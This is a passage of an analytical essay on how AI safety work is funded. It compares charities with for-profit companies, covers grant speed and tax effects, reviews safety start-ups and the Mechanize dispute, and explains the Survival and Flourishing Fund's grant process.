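Advocacy has a similar problem. Manifund runs Frame, a fellowship for video creators who help the public understand AI. The creators could sell advertising, but advertisers pay for attention, and an alarming or soothing video may get more attention than an accurate one. Carol N and Austin accept that the best creators can earn a living this way, but call the link between what makes money in the media and what is good "definitely tenuous". Charities can reasonably keep doing public education, and lobbying up to the cap.

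### Companies that no investor will start

Some work has customers but still cannot get started as a company. Anastasia Gamick works at Convergent Research, which sets up focused research organisations, a form suited to problems whose solution is a public good. In *Companies that should exist*, she instead describes businesses in areas such as biosecurity and diagnostics that could eventually support themselves on revenue, but that need funding first and do not meet any investor's usual criteria.

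Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, usually have to return their investors' money within about ten years. They tolerate failure in roughly three-quarters of their investments because a few return 20 times the stake or more. The companies that Gamick has in mind might return three to five times the stake. If a fund put equal amounts into 15 of them, and 11 failed while four tripled, it would get back 0.8 times its money. If one of those four had returned 30 times its stake, the fund would have got back 2.6 times its money. A venture investor therefore has good reason to turn down a sound business that could return only a few times the stake.

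Other investors arrive too late. Private equity firms buy businesses that already produce cash, and growth investors typically want at least $10 million in revenue. Lenders ask for collateral or predictable income, and infrastructure funds want signed contracts before construction begins. Founders usually cannot cover the cost from savings. Gamick adds that most foundations do not fund companies. Existential-risk funders are somewhat more open to doing so. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts applications from companies and may offer a grant or an investment. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and reasoning, which closed in February 2026, also admitted companies but held them to a higher standard than nonprofits.

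Gamick's main biosecurity example is far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms. She argues that the technology exists but that no company is building the means to distribute and install it at scale. A co-founder of Aerolamp, which sells far-UVC lamps, disagreed in a comment on her essay, writing that Aerolamp and its competitors are not short of funding and that several of them already sell affordable products. According to the co-founder, people mostly do not want to pay to prevent airborne disease, and nobody has found out how to change that.

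The commenter's diagnosis is more convincing, because the commenter has tried to sell the lamps and because the diagnosis fits the economics. A restaurant owner who installs them pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to diners and to everyone the diners would otherwise have infected. The owner cannot charge those people. Gamick partly concedes the point when she writes that a far-UVC company would have to convince its market to exist. Her figures for antibiotics also suggest a shortage of revenue. A new antibiotic costs about $1.5 billion to develop and brings in an average of about $46 million a year, so recovering the development cost would take almost 33 years, even if making the drug were free.

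Biobot Analytics is a better illustration of the shortage of capital. It tests wastewater for pathogens, has government contracts and became the main partner of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for national monitoring. Investors put in more than $40 million, and after nearly a decade the result was modest by venture standards. That result shows why an investor might decline to fund the next such company, although it does not prove that such companies cannot start, since Biobot did raise money.

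Gamick thinks patient investors could fill the gap and still earn good returns. Her target is a fund that returns 2.5 to 4 times its money, at 15–25% a year, while holding its investments for ten to twenty years or longer. These figures are inconsistent unless the fund returns much of the money early. Quadrupling the money requires about 15% a year over ten years or 7% over twenty, and multiplying it by 2.5 requires about 10% or 5%. Gamick puts the historical return on public markets at roughly 10%, so many of these investors would earn no more than from an index fund, with far more risk. They would also have to value the social benefit, which makes their money partly philanthropic.

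A founder in this position should first find out whether the business lacks investors or buyers. Patient capital helps with a shortage of investors. If buyers are missing, a commitment to purchase may help more, like the $925 million that Stripe's Frontier initiative committed to carbon removal. Verification hardware may need both patient capital and purchase commitments.

### How quickly does the money arrive?

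The speed of funding can matter as much as the amount. A monitoring tool for this year's AI agents may be obsolete by the time a grant arrives. The times below come from the IRS, funders' own statements (including the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* for its 2024 hardware round), and Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal*, which describes the terms of a leading start-up accelerator.

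| Source | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round of 2026 | Deadline (22 April) to planned results (September) | About five months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, hardware round of 2024 | Deadline (6 October) to expected awards (end of December) | Under three months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, advance "speculation" grants | Approval to payment | Usually within a month |
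| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and reasoning call | Proposal to first reply | Six to eight weeks |
| IRS, full application for charity status | Application to decision, early 2026 | 191 days or less for 80% of decisions |
| IRS, short application for charity status | Application to decision, early 2026 | 22 days or less for 80% of decisions |
| Nathoo, Y Combinator investment of $500,000 | Acceptance to commitment | Same day |

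The comparison makes Y Combinator look faster than it is, because it leaves out the time founders spend applying and waiting to be accepted. Y Combinator also takes 7% of the company in return for the first $125,000, and the other $375,000 turns into shares on the terms of a later investment. If that investment capped the company's value at $15 million, Y Combinator would receive another 2.5%.

Grants carry a different risk because the funder may change its plans. Coefficient Giving stopped accepting proposals for its forecasting call on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

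Getting charity status can take longer than getting a grant. In early 2026, the IRS had not yet assigned reviewers to full applications received after 8 September 2025. Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn’t recognized name change?* (2026) attributes the delay to a staff shortage. The short form is much quicker, but only small organisations may use it. According to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*, an applicant can request faster review if it would otherwise lose a grant it needs to keep operating. A project can also avoid the wait by joining a fiscal sponsor, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts in place of charity status.

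Luthien, which develops tools for AI coding agents, announced in early 2026 that it was changing from a nonprofit to a PBC, partly because of these delays. It said that grants moved more slowly than its market and that it was still waiting for the IRS. Even with faster grants, Luthien would have had a reason to change, because it had joined Seldon Lab, an accelerator programme that ran from January to April and admitted only for-profit companies.

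Donors can move quickly. Manifund says it processes grants in days, and Coefficient Giving approved its institute for mathematicians in 12 days. Grants are therefore slow mostly because of how funders organise their work and how few people they employ. A founder whose only complaint is speed should look for a quicker donor and a fiscal sponsor before giving up the charity form.

### Charities that live on fees

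Some organisations that struggle to raise donations need a new source of income but can keep their legal form. Manifund covers most of its costs with a 5% fee on donations made through its platform. Carol N and Austin explain that Manifund could ask donors for operating grants instead, but the fee ties its income to its usefulness. If donors and projects stop finding the platform helpful, they will leave and Manifund will close.

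The 5% fee measures what donors find convenient, which is not quite the same as what does good. A $100,000 donation brings in $5,000 whether the project succeeds or fails. Covering staff costs of $600,000 a year would also take $12 million a year in donations. Manifund reports that $18 million has gone to projects since it began, and a 5% fee on that would have raised about $900,000 in total.

Fiscal sponsors have a longer history of charging fees. Most charge the projects they house, at rates that vary widely with the services they provide, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal sponsorship is on the rise*. Because their income begins with the first project, they need little capital and do not need to sell shares.

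Most AI safety courses and fellowships are free, but they could charge. Carol N and Austin suggest charging students, taking a share of their later income, or billing organisations that recruit from the programmes. Employers have the most money, but charging them carries the greatest risk of distorting the training. If AI companies paid for each graduate they hired, a programme would have reason to prepare people for jobs at those companies and neglect careers in independent research or government. Billing a mixture of charities, government bodies and companies would reduce that risk, though the charities' fees would still come largely from donors.

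## Is a company a better vehicle than a charity?

A charity funded by fees already has some of the benefits of a company, but it can fund its growth only from its surplus, loans or donations. Some people who advise founders think the harm this limit does to the field outweighs the benefits of the charity form.

### The case for companies

Carol N and Austin argue that much of the value of starting an organisation comes from the chance that it becomes very large, and that companies have a better chance because their growth compounds. Suppose a firm sells $1 million of monitoring software a year. It might sell a fifth of its shares for $5 million and hire 20 engineers long before its revenue could cover their salaries. If revenue then reaches $5 million, the firm can sell more shares at a higher price. A charity with the same customers would have to find a donor or lender for each step. Investors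 sometimes fund growth before a company knows how it will earn money, as they did at Google, although Google already had a product people wanted. Carol N and Austin concede that founders without such a product may be better off with a charity.

Customers also give quicker feedback than donors, because they stop paying for a product they dislike. A charity may wait three to twelve months between fundraising rounds, and grant-makers then have to guess what people they will never meet would want from it. Dave Orr, quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, writes that nonprofits easily end up doing things that sound good to funders but have no effect on the world. *AI Safety Needs Startups*, an essay by the training programme BlueDot, similarly argues that researchers can keep a project alive for years by persuading grant-makers and each other, even if nobody uses the results. BlueDot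 has an interest in making this argument, since it helps people found safety start-ups.

Relying on a few grant-makers is also risky. The FTX Future Fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million in six months, then closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022. A company that loses an investor can look for another, and there are many more investors than grant-makers. BlueDot puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, more than 300 times what the funders in Manifund's survey gave that year. Its example of fast fundraising is Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million in one round. But that company looks for better ways to train AI, so its fundraising is little evidence of how willing investors are to fund safety work.

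Shares help with recruitment, and they can also give successful founders their own money to donate or invest. Austin's example is Joey Savoie, who created Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities. Savoie still has to persuade donors whenever he wants to fund something. If he had built an equally successful company, he could have funded new projects himself and would have known from experience which founders to back. The field already depends on the fortune of one company founder, Moskovitz.

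Finally, a safety technique protects people only if somebody installs it. BlueDot notes that the cryptography behind end-to-end encryption was mature before WhatsApp brought it to billions of people. A manager who may never read a research paper can buy a safety product from an ordinary budget, and a government can more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy. These are good arguments for distribution through companies, but BlueDot's examples, which also include Volvo's seat belt and Apple's security chips, come from firms that already had large markets. The examples support persuading a big company to adopt a safeguard at least as well as they support founding a new company.

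### Objections and replies

Ben Stewart's main objection to Carol N and Austin is that a founder usually can't achieve both outstanding profit and outstanding impact. A handful of companies earn most start-up profits, and a small share of projects may likewise do most of the good, though Stewart suspects that impact is less unequal than profit. Achieving an outstanding result of either kind usually takes obsession, and nobody can be obsessed with two different aims at once. The aims may agree at ordinary levels of success, because a safety product needs users, but they diverge at the extremes. A cheap monitor for leaked passwords could sell to a million firms, while only five developers might need the monitor that prevents the most harm.

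Stewart concludes that a company with large profits and little impact is of no interest to someone who wants to reduce risk, and that one with a large impact but small profits could plausibly have been a charity. Austin agrees that the biggest corporations are not obviously the most useful. Stewart's second claim is weaker, because a company that breaks even on a budget of $5 million a year leaves donors with that $5 million to spend on something else. A charity that charges fees could do the same, but only if it could reach that size without selling shares.

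This saving matters less if donations become abundant, as Stewart expects. Stewart also disputes that investors are better at handing out large sums. Venture capital firms place roughly $4 million to $8 million per employee each year, according to a loose estimate that Stewart took from an AI model. Coefficient Giving, with about $1 billion in annual grants and 170 staff, gives $5.9 million per employee. On these figures, venture capital places more money in total because it employs far more people, perhaps 60,000 to 100,000. To give away $10 billion a year at Coefficient's rate, donors would need about 1,700 staff, which would be difficult but not unrealistic to hire.

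Carol N replied that grant-makers may be slow because they are afraid of funding something harmful, in which case more money would not speed them up. She may be right, but that is little reason to prefer investors. They have less reason to be afraid because, as Stewart notes, bankruptcy limits what an investor can lose, while everyone else bears any wider damage. A funder that cares about extinction has to count that damage, so it will sometimes have a good reason to be slower.

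Stewart is also unimpressed by the argument from founders' wealth, because a chief executive's pay partly reflects influence over the board and so is a poor guide to who should direct the next round of funding. Stewart adds that charities can pay well too, citing the head of the Gates Foundation, who earns $1.7 million a year. Stewart is fairly confident that Savoie has influenced more money through his charities than he could have expected to earn and donate. But Stewart accepts that companies reward extreme success much better than charities do, and that funders should do something about it.

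Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, tells founders to try a charity first. Quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, Woods says that charities "slightly distort" a founder's incentives while companies "massively distort" them. A donor wants to improve the world, even if the donor is wrong about how, whereas most customers want their own problems solved quickly. More money then only takes the founder in the wrong direction faster. BlueDot replies that researchers also have bad incentives, such as the pull of prestigious conferences and the need to please grant-makers. That is true, but it does not show that the two distortions are equally large. Woods has the better argument where the donor cares about catastrophes and the customer does not.

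BlueDot also admits that many start-ups with a strong safety purpose will drift into making AI more capable, or into neighbouring markets that grow faster. It adds that drift can be healthy if the original plan was bad. This is true of changes to the plan, such as dropping a monitor that nobody can use, but a company that gives up its safety purpose has not corrected a mistake from its founders' point of view.

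Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, suggests why the drift tends to go in one direction in a discussion under *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*. Habryka argues that people in this field differ from other entrepreneurs mainly in expecting very powerful AI and AI that speeds up AI research, so if they look for profit where they know more than their competitors, they will end up building those technologies. Habryka considers most start-ups good for the world and worries only about this small group. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has described how this drift could happen without anyone deciding on it. Each step is easy for a founder to justify at the time, and by the end there may be no easy way back.

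Critics also worry that safety products help developers to race. A company that can monitor its AI agents will give them more work, so the developer that sells the agents will earn more and spend some of that revenue on its next model. Defenders answer that developers race for money and national advantage and would do so without safety tools. That answer is convincing for tools that don't affect customers' willingness to buy AI, but the best-selling tools are likely to increase it. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, the investor Geoff Ralston, whose Safe AI Fund backs companies that sell safeguards, presents this effect as a benefit. He expects safeguards to make faster adoption possible, much as computer security did for online business.

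The worry also applies to charities, since a safety method that a charity publishes for free can make a model easier to sell, but the charity's income does not rise with sales of AI. Ralston himself says that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with the most serious dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, and he calls for public money and international cooperation to address them.

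### The tax advantage against the chance of growth

The 59% tax advantage that Carol N and Austin calculated for charities is certain, but a company might not grow tenfold. Suppose that, tax aside, a company would be the same size as the charity except for an extra chance *p* of growing tenfold. Its expected size would be 1 + 9*p*, which equals the charity's 1.59 when *p* is about 6.5%. A founder who thinks the company form adds a smaller chance than that should prefer the charity, if size is all that matters.

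The 59% break-even point is based on the old top-bracket saving of 37%. The 2025 tax law lowers it by limiting the saving to 35% and by allowing a deduction only for donations above 0.5% of income, which is $5,000 for someone with an income of $1 million.

| Source of the money | Extra money for a charity | Extra chance of tenfold growth a company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Top-bracket donor before 2026 (37%) | 59% | 6.5 points |
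| Top-bracket donor now (35%), ignoring the floor | 54% | 6.0 points |
| Income of $1 million, gift of $100,000, with the floor | 50% | 5.5 points |
| Income of $1 million, gift of $20,000, with the floor | 36% | 4.0 points |
| Donor in the 24% bracket, ignoring the floor | 32% | 3.5 points |
| Private foundation or donor-advised fund | None | None |

The last row matters most in this field. Donors to a foundation or a donor-advised fund take their deduction when they pay the money in. If the fund later supports a company, it gives up no further deduction, though it must do the extra checks the law requires. A founder who expects to rely on grants from such funders can largely ignore the 59%.

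Gifts of shares have the opposite effect. An AI company employee might own shares worth $100 that originally cost almost nothing. If the employee sells them to support a company, federal tax takes up to $23.80 and leaves $76.20. If the employee gives them to a public charity, the charity receives the full $100 and the employee saves another $35 in tax through the deduction. The gift then costs the employee $41.20, so the charity receives $2.43 for each dollar the employee gives up. The company's chance would need to be 16 percentage points higher to make up for that. Annual limits on deductions shrink the advantage for founders who give away most of their wealth, but many of the field's likely new donors hold shares of this kind.

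The lost tax deduction matters for gifts to a company but not for investment in it. An investor who buys shares expects to get the money back with a profit and may never have considered a donation.

The calculation also treats impact as proportional to size. If impact grew only with the square root of size, so that an organisation had to become four times as large to do twice as much good, the break-even chance at the old 37% rate would rise from 6.5% to 12%, which is more than Carol N and Austin's ten points. Also, only the difference between the two forms counts, so if donors now let charities grow tenfold as well, the company's extra chance shrinks.

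The risk of harm matters much more than the risk of failure. If the company form raised the chance of tenfold growth by ten percentage points, it could also raise the chance of total failure by 31 points before it lost its advantage over a charity. But a company that has grown tenfold can do ten times the damage. Suppose that some of the companies that grow this much turn harmful, and that each does as much harm as a good one of the same size does good. The company form loses its advantage if this happens to 16% of them. Founders who use the calculation therefore need to estimate both how often safety companies succeed and how often the successful ones turn harmful.

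### How safety companies have fared

Some safety companies have raised a lot of money. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, from investors that included Anthropic (SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025)). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026)). Goodfire says customers use its platform to monitor models and improve their behaviour. Improving behaviour could make models safer, more capable or both, so Goodfire might speed up AI progress even if it stays faithful to its safety mission.

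Gray Swan attacks AI models to find their weaknesses and sells software that blocks such attacks. In May 2026 it announced a $40 million investment and more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Gray Swan, 2026). The deal valued the company at $200 million, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* in Forbes' Bosnian edition. Developers had cited its tests in 11 of the reports they publish about the risks of new models. These citations are better evidence of influence than the valuation, because they show that developers used the work before release.

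These sums are still small compared with donations. Goodfire's and Gray Swan's 2026 rounds add up to $190 million, about a tenth of the funders' donations forecast for that year in Manifund's survey. Other safety companies raised money too, but the $190 billion of venture investment in AI is a poor guide to how much a safety founder can expect to raise.

The companies' funding also doesn't show how much they earn, and neither has published a revenue figure. Alice, a firm outside the existential-risk ecosystem that protects online platforms and AI systems from abuse, has published one. In August 2026 it reported that it was approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue and that its AI business had grown more than 500% in two years (Alice, 2026). But it has raised $280 million, has spent nearly a decade tracking fraud and extremism online, and did not say how much of its revenue comes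 from AI. Alice's revenue shows that companies will pay for protection against misuse. It is unclear whether they will pay as much for protection against a model that schemes.

Some organisations have moved from one form towards the other. Coordinal Research, which wants to automate safety research, was planned as a company but moved towards nonprofit status in 2025. Its founder, who wrote *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, had hoped to bring new money into the field but found few markets outside computer security and model testing that were large and important for safety. Apollo Research and Luthien have since moved the other way.

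The harshest critic in the comments on that post wrote that every company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed the claim to companies that build general-purpose frontier AI, a group that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Another commenter listed Goodfire and Gray Swan among the companies that help. The disagreement over safety companies is therefore partly about which companies to count.

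This evidence covers fewer than ten companies, and they are not a random sample. Start-ups announce investments and famous customers, while many that fail close without explaining why. BlueDot counts visible failure as an advantage of companies because others can learn from it, but a bankruptcy shows only that a company ran out of money. Goodfire and Gray Swan are also only two or three years old. Their record so far shows that some safety work can attract capital and customers, but it cannot show how often success leads a company away from safety, which is the most important input to the growth calculation.

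### The Mechanize dispute

The case that critics of safety start-ups cite most often began at a charity. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, launched the company Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. It said it aimed to "enable the full automation of the economy", and it estimated its market as the total wages of the world's workers, about $60 trillion a year. *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI models attempt tasks such as fixing software and are graded on the results. Leading developers buy these simulations and use the grades to train their models.

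Critics complained that Mechanize would speed up AI. They also objected that donors worried about AI risk had paid for Epoch's research, and that its staff were now using what they had learned for the opposite purpose. Barnett denied that any donated money had gone into Mechanize and said that the company did not plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's datasets or tools. He also rejected the idea that a past grant to an employer should bind its staff for life. Other defenders said that the founders had doubted the usual arguments about AI risk well before they left Epoch, so if they are right, profit did not change the founders' minds.

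Early in 2026 Mechanize said it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. By August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's 35 staff and license its technology, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up on*. Google has since completed the deal, and Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August (Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026)). The reported price was more than seven times Gray Swan's valuation. This supports Habryka's argument, because people with expertise in how AI improves earned far more from making models capable than Gray Swan's founders had earned from making them secure.

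The dispute is weaker evidence against the company form than critics suggest. Epoch was a nonprofit throughout, and its nonprofit status protected its money and data but could not stop its researchers from leaving with their skills. A charity could reduce that risk by hiring only people who share its donors' fears. This would harm an organisation that forecasts AI progress, because it would lose the colleagues most likely to notice when those fears are exaggerated.

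## How can philanthropic money reach companies?

Some donors fund companies on purpose, unlike in the Mechanize case, where critics feared that donations had ended up helping a company. These donors can make grants, buy shares or promise to pay for results. The choice determines who loses the money if the company fails and who keeps the profit if it succeeds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly makes grants, and publishes enough about its methods for readers to follow a grant from application to payment.

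### How a fund for charities came to pay companies

Jaan Tallinn used to make grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that also provides services to university researchers. In 2019 the charity used about $2 million of his donations to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which took over much of this grant-making. According to SFF, Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded the charity, set up the fund with Tallinn's support. The first round distributed $2.01 million, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

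The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects applications and publishes recommendations, and a donor-advised fund then pays the charities. Companies could not apply to SFF at first, and its *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) still required applicants to be charities or to have a charity as host.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first let companies apply in its second round of 2023. Its *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) offered them non-dilutive grants, for which the donor takes no shares. Most or all of this money was to come from Tallinn through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), and none from the Future of Life Institute, the charity that co-funded the round. SFC is a PBC whose main client is Tallinn. It describes its work as philanthropy "to support the survival and flourishing of humanity" and also develops the software SFF uses to evaluate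 applications.

A PBC that passes on a donor's own money to a company is not legally required to supervise the grant, whereas a donor-advised fund must do so in much the same way as a private foundation. The donor gets no US tax deduction for money sent through the PBC, but this makes no difference to someone who owes no US income tax.

In the 2024 funding round for verification hardware, three firms (Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec) received $3.03 million of the $4.10 million awarded. Tallinn and Blake Borgeson provided all of the firms' money, while the Future of Life Institute funded only universities and charities.

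### Application and early payment

Ulyssean, the start-up that makes security tools for AI data centres, has received money from SFF's donors two years running. In 2024 its chief executive, Jacob Lagerros, received at least $100,000 for hardware prototypes through a charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. That money came from SFF's Initiative Committee, which chooses grants without waiting for applications. By 2025 Ulyssean was a PBC and could receive a grant directly.

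A company that applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) must already be incorporated and have its own bank account. Under SFF's March 2026 rules, it must normally be in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. SFF may make exceptions, but a company elsewhere would probably have to accept stricter commitments to open-source development or other legal restrictions. Charities can apply from most countries, except those that the United States has declared foreign adversaries.

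The application form also requests a speculation grant, an early payment that one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) trusted advisers can approve before the main evaluation. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* lists about 40 of these advisers, called speculators, with a combined budget of roughly $20 million in February 2025. Only a speculation grant guarantees an application a place in the main round. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, so a company will usually have to persuade a speculator first.

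SFF deducts the early payment, called a speculation grant, from the final award. In the 2025 round, Ulyssean received a speculation grant of $170,000 and a final recommendation of $186,000, so it was due another $16,000. If the recommendation had been $100,000, Ulyssean would have kept the full $170,000.

Speculators have a reason to choose well, because SFF adjusts their budgets after each round. Suppose a speculator with a budget of $200,000 approves a grant of $50,000, leaving $150,000. Evaluators in the next round then rate the grant against the best use of money in that round. If they value it at $33,000, and Tallinn decides to pay three times the rated value, SFF adds $99,000 to the speculator's budget, bringing it to $249,000. Speculators never receive this money and only gain the right to recommend more grants.

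### How the S-Process sets the amount

The main evaluation is the S-Process, short for "simulation process". It turns the opinions of several evaluators, called recommenders, into dollar amounts without requiring them to agree.

Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar to an applicant would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. Tallinn, the funder, makes similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender allocate his money. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates. Software then allocates the budget in small steps, for example $1,000 at a time. Each step goes to the recommender for whom the next dollar has the highest value in Tallinn's estimates, and that recommender in effect passes it to the applicant for whom they value it most.

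Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to allocate between a company and a charity. She rates the company's first dollar at 1 and thinks the value of further money falls steadily to zero at $400,000. She rates the charity's first dollar at 0.5, with the value falling steadily to zero at $200,000. The company receives the first $200,000, because until then its next dollar is worth more than the charity's first. The software then divides the remaining $100,000 equally. The company ends up with $250,000 and the charity with $50,000, and the next dollar would be worth 0.375 at either.

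The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the system is meant to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. A recommender who thinks a company is worthless would not reduce its award, because that recommender's share of the budget would go elsewhere. All of Ulyssean's $186,000 came from a group of three recommenders that SFF had set up to consider how AI affects freedom, and the other nine recommenders allocated nothing to it.

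This method helps unusual projects, but it gives sceptics little power to stop one they think is harmful. In the same round, the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned it. They could argue with their colleagues, but only Tallinn could overrule the result. He may adjust the final amounts, and he decides how much weight each recommender gets.

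The process also has a partial counterweight, a simulated extra recommender that uses the average of the real recommenders' ratings. The simulated recommender allocated $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, including $108,000 of Ovelle Bio's award.

### Checks and the award letter

After a company wins a recommendation, SFC's checks, including background checks, can take one to three months. A charity usually receives its money within about 20 working days, but its donor-advised fund may need another one to three months, so being a company does not necessarily delay payment. A round takes six to eight months from announcement to results, so a company with no early payment might wait seven to eleven months in all.

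SFC then sends an award letter for the company to sign. The model version, *Grant Funding Award*, is short:

- The company may spend the money only on the stated purpose unless SFC agrees otherwise in writing.
- It must send SFC whatever reports the letter lists, if any.
- It must cover the costs if someone makes a claim against Tallinn or SFC because of its business.
- It may not transfer the grant to anyone else.

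SFC receives no shares, repayment or part of the profits. The third condition, known as an indemnity, protects Tallinn only if the company can pay, and a start-up that has just caused serious harm may well be bankrupt.

The terms in SFC's model letter are looser than those a private foundation must impose. The letter has no standard terms on annual reports, repayment of misspent money or lobbying, so SFC would have to rely on general contract law to recover anything the company misspent. SFF also generally does not follow what recipients do after a grant.

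The Survival and Flourishing Fund says on its 2026 application page that, by default, grantees must release the resulting intellectual property under open licences. It makes exceptions, for instance for the designs of components that reveal tampering, because publishing them could help an attacker. The open-licence requirement could cost a software company more than giving up a few per cent of its shares, since competitors could copy whatever the grant paid for.

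### Companies in the 2026 round

SFF recommended $63.64 million in its 2026 main round, against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Without Dustin Moskovitz's contribution, the total would still have been about $35 million. The main rounds have exceeded the top of their estimates since late 2022, so applicants have little reason to treat the estimate as a ceiling.

The grant list that the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes does not mark which recipients are companies. These four are the clearest cases:

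| Company | Purpose of the grant | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperSec | Hardware security for verifying AI use and protecting models from theft | $274,000 | $324,000 | $598,000 |
| Ulyssean PBC | Verification and security tools | $92,000 | $246,000 | $338,000 |
| Apollo Research PBC | Work on scheming AI and on governance | $9,000 | $306,000 | $315,000 |
| Pronomos Capital Management | Education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions | $250,000 | None | $250,000 |

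Together they received $1.5 million, or 2.4% of the round. A few other recipients, such as Authensor ($100,000) and Softmax ($90,000), also appear to be companies, but including them would not change the share much. The low share may reflect a shortage of company applicants as much as the recommenders' preferences. In the 2024 hardware round, where much of the expertise was in engineering firms, companies received 74% of the money.

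Some technical projects also received SFF funding through a charity. The $2.98 million for Oath Technologies, nearly twice what the four companies received combined, went to the charity Convergent Research. A team that needs a grant but not yet investors can often use a charity as a host in this way and postpone choosing a legal form.

SFC now intends to expand and is hiring staff to develop the evaluation software. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, published an update in 2026 on its plans for the following year and its attitude to risk. The companies in the table depend less on Tallinn than the first company applicants did, because Moskovitz provided 70% of the money for TamperSec, Ulyssean and Apollo.

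### Who bears the loss and who keeps the gain?

With a non-dilutive grant, the donor bears any loss and the company's owners keep any gain. Other ways of paying a company split losses and gains differently.

| Route | Who bears the loss if the work fails | Who keeps the financial gain if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Non-dilutive grant | The donor | The company's owners |
| Program-related investment | The foundation | The foundation, in proportion to its shares, and the other owners |
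| Personal investment | The donor | The donor and the other owners |
| Philanthropic LLC | The donor who funds it | The LLC if it bought shares; otherwise the company's owners |
| Venture fund with a safety mission | The fund's investors | The fund's investors and managers, and the other owners |
| Prize | Everyone who tried | The winner |
| Advance purchase commitment | The company and its investors | The company's owners |
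| Reward after success | The founders and early investors | The founders and early investors |

**Program-related investments** let a private foundation buy shares in a company or lend it money for a charitable purpose. Under US tax law, the main purpose must be charitable, making money may not be a significant purpose, and the foundation may not use the investment for lobbying or elections. It helps the foundation's case if an investor interested only in profit would have refused the same terms. The investment may still make a profit.

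A program-related investment counts towards the 5% of assets that a foundation must normally spend on charitable work each year. If the company later repays the original sum, the foundation has to spend it again, so the same $1 million could support one safety company now and another in ten years. However, lawyers have to document the charitable purpose and the usual supervision rules apply, so the method suits a $2 million stake better than a $50,000 one.

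**Personal investment** is simpler, because donors may put their own taxed money into any company. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and Fortune (2020) traces his concern about superhuman AI to that experience. His investment also gave him a financial interest in a company building the technology he came to fear. Donors who invest this way can give the profits to charity, but nobody can require them to.

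**A philanthropic LLC** is a private company through which a donor can make grants, buy shares and pay for political work. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative is the best-known example. The donor gets no tax deduction for putting money in and can take it out again. An LLC has no minimum annual payout and does not have to publish its grants or supervise the companies that receive them. It is therefore fast and flexible, but the public has to trust the owner's intentions.

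**Venture funds with a safety mission**, such as Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund, pool money from several investors. The managers commonly keep about a fifth of the profits. If a donor put in $1 million and the investment tripled, the managers would take $400,000 and the donor would receive $2.6 million, before annual fees. The donor benefits from the managers' skill in choosing companies but loses control over how they balance safety against returns.

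There is some evidence that investors with social aims influence which companies get money. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) studied all PBCs registered in Delaware and found that they raised venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary corporations. Investment in PBCs rose when venture firms set up funds with social aims, and fell after states restricted how the investors behind those firms could use social criteria. Founders who choose the PBC form may differ in other ways that could explain the doubled rate, but the response to new funds and laws is harder to explain unless investors' values play a part. The study covers PBCs of every kind, so it is weak evidence about how much money an AI safety company could expect.

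**Prizes** shift the cost of failed attempts from the donor to the people doing the work. Suppose five teams each spend $1 million to compete for a $3 million prize. The winner gains $2 million, the others lose $4 million between them, and the donor gets $5 million of effort for $3 million. A large prize, such as the $5 million to $20 million SFC offers for inspections between AI developers, attracts teams that already have money but does little for a team that can't pay its staff until the winner is announced.

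**An advance purchase commitment** is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if someone makes it. The company still bears the risk that its technology fails, but it no longer has to worry that nobody will buy the product. Such a promise suits verification hardware better than open-ended research, because a buyer can specify in advance what a device must do.

### Paying for proven impact

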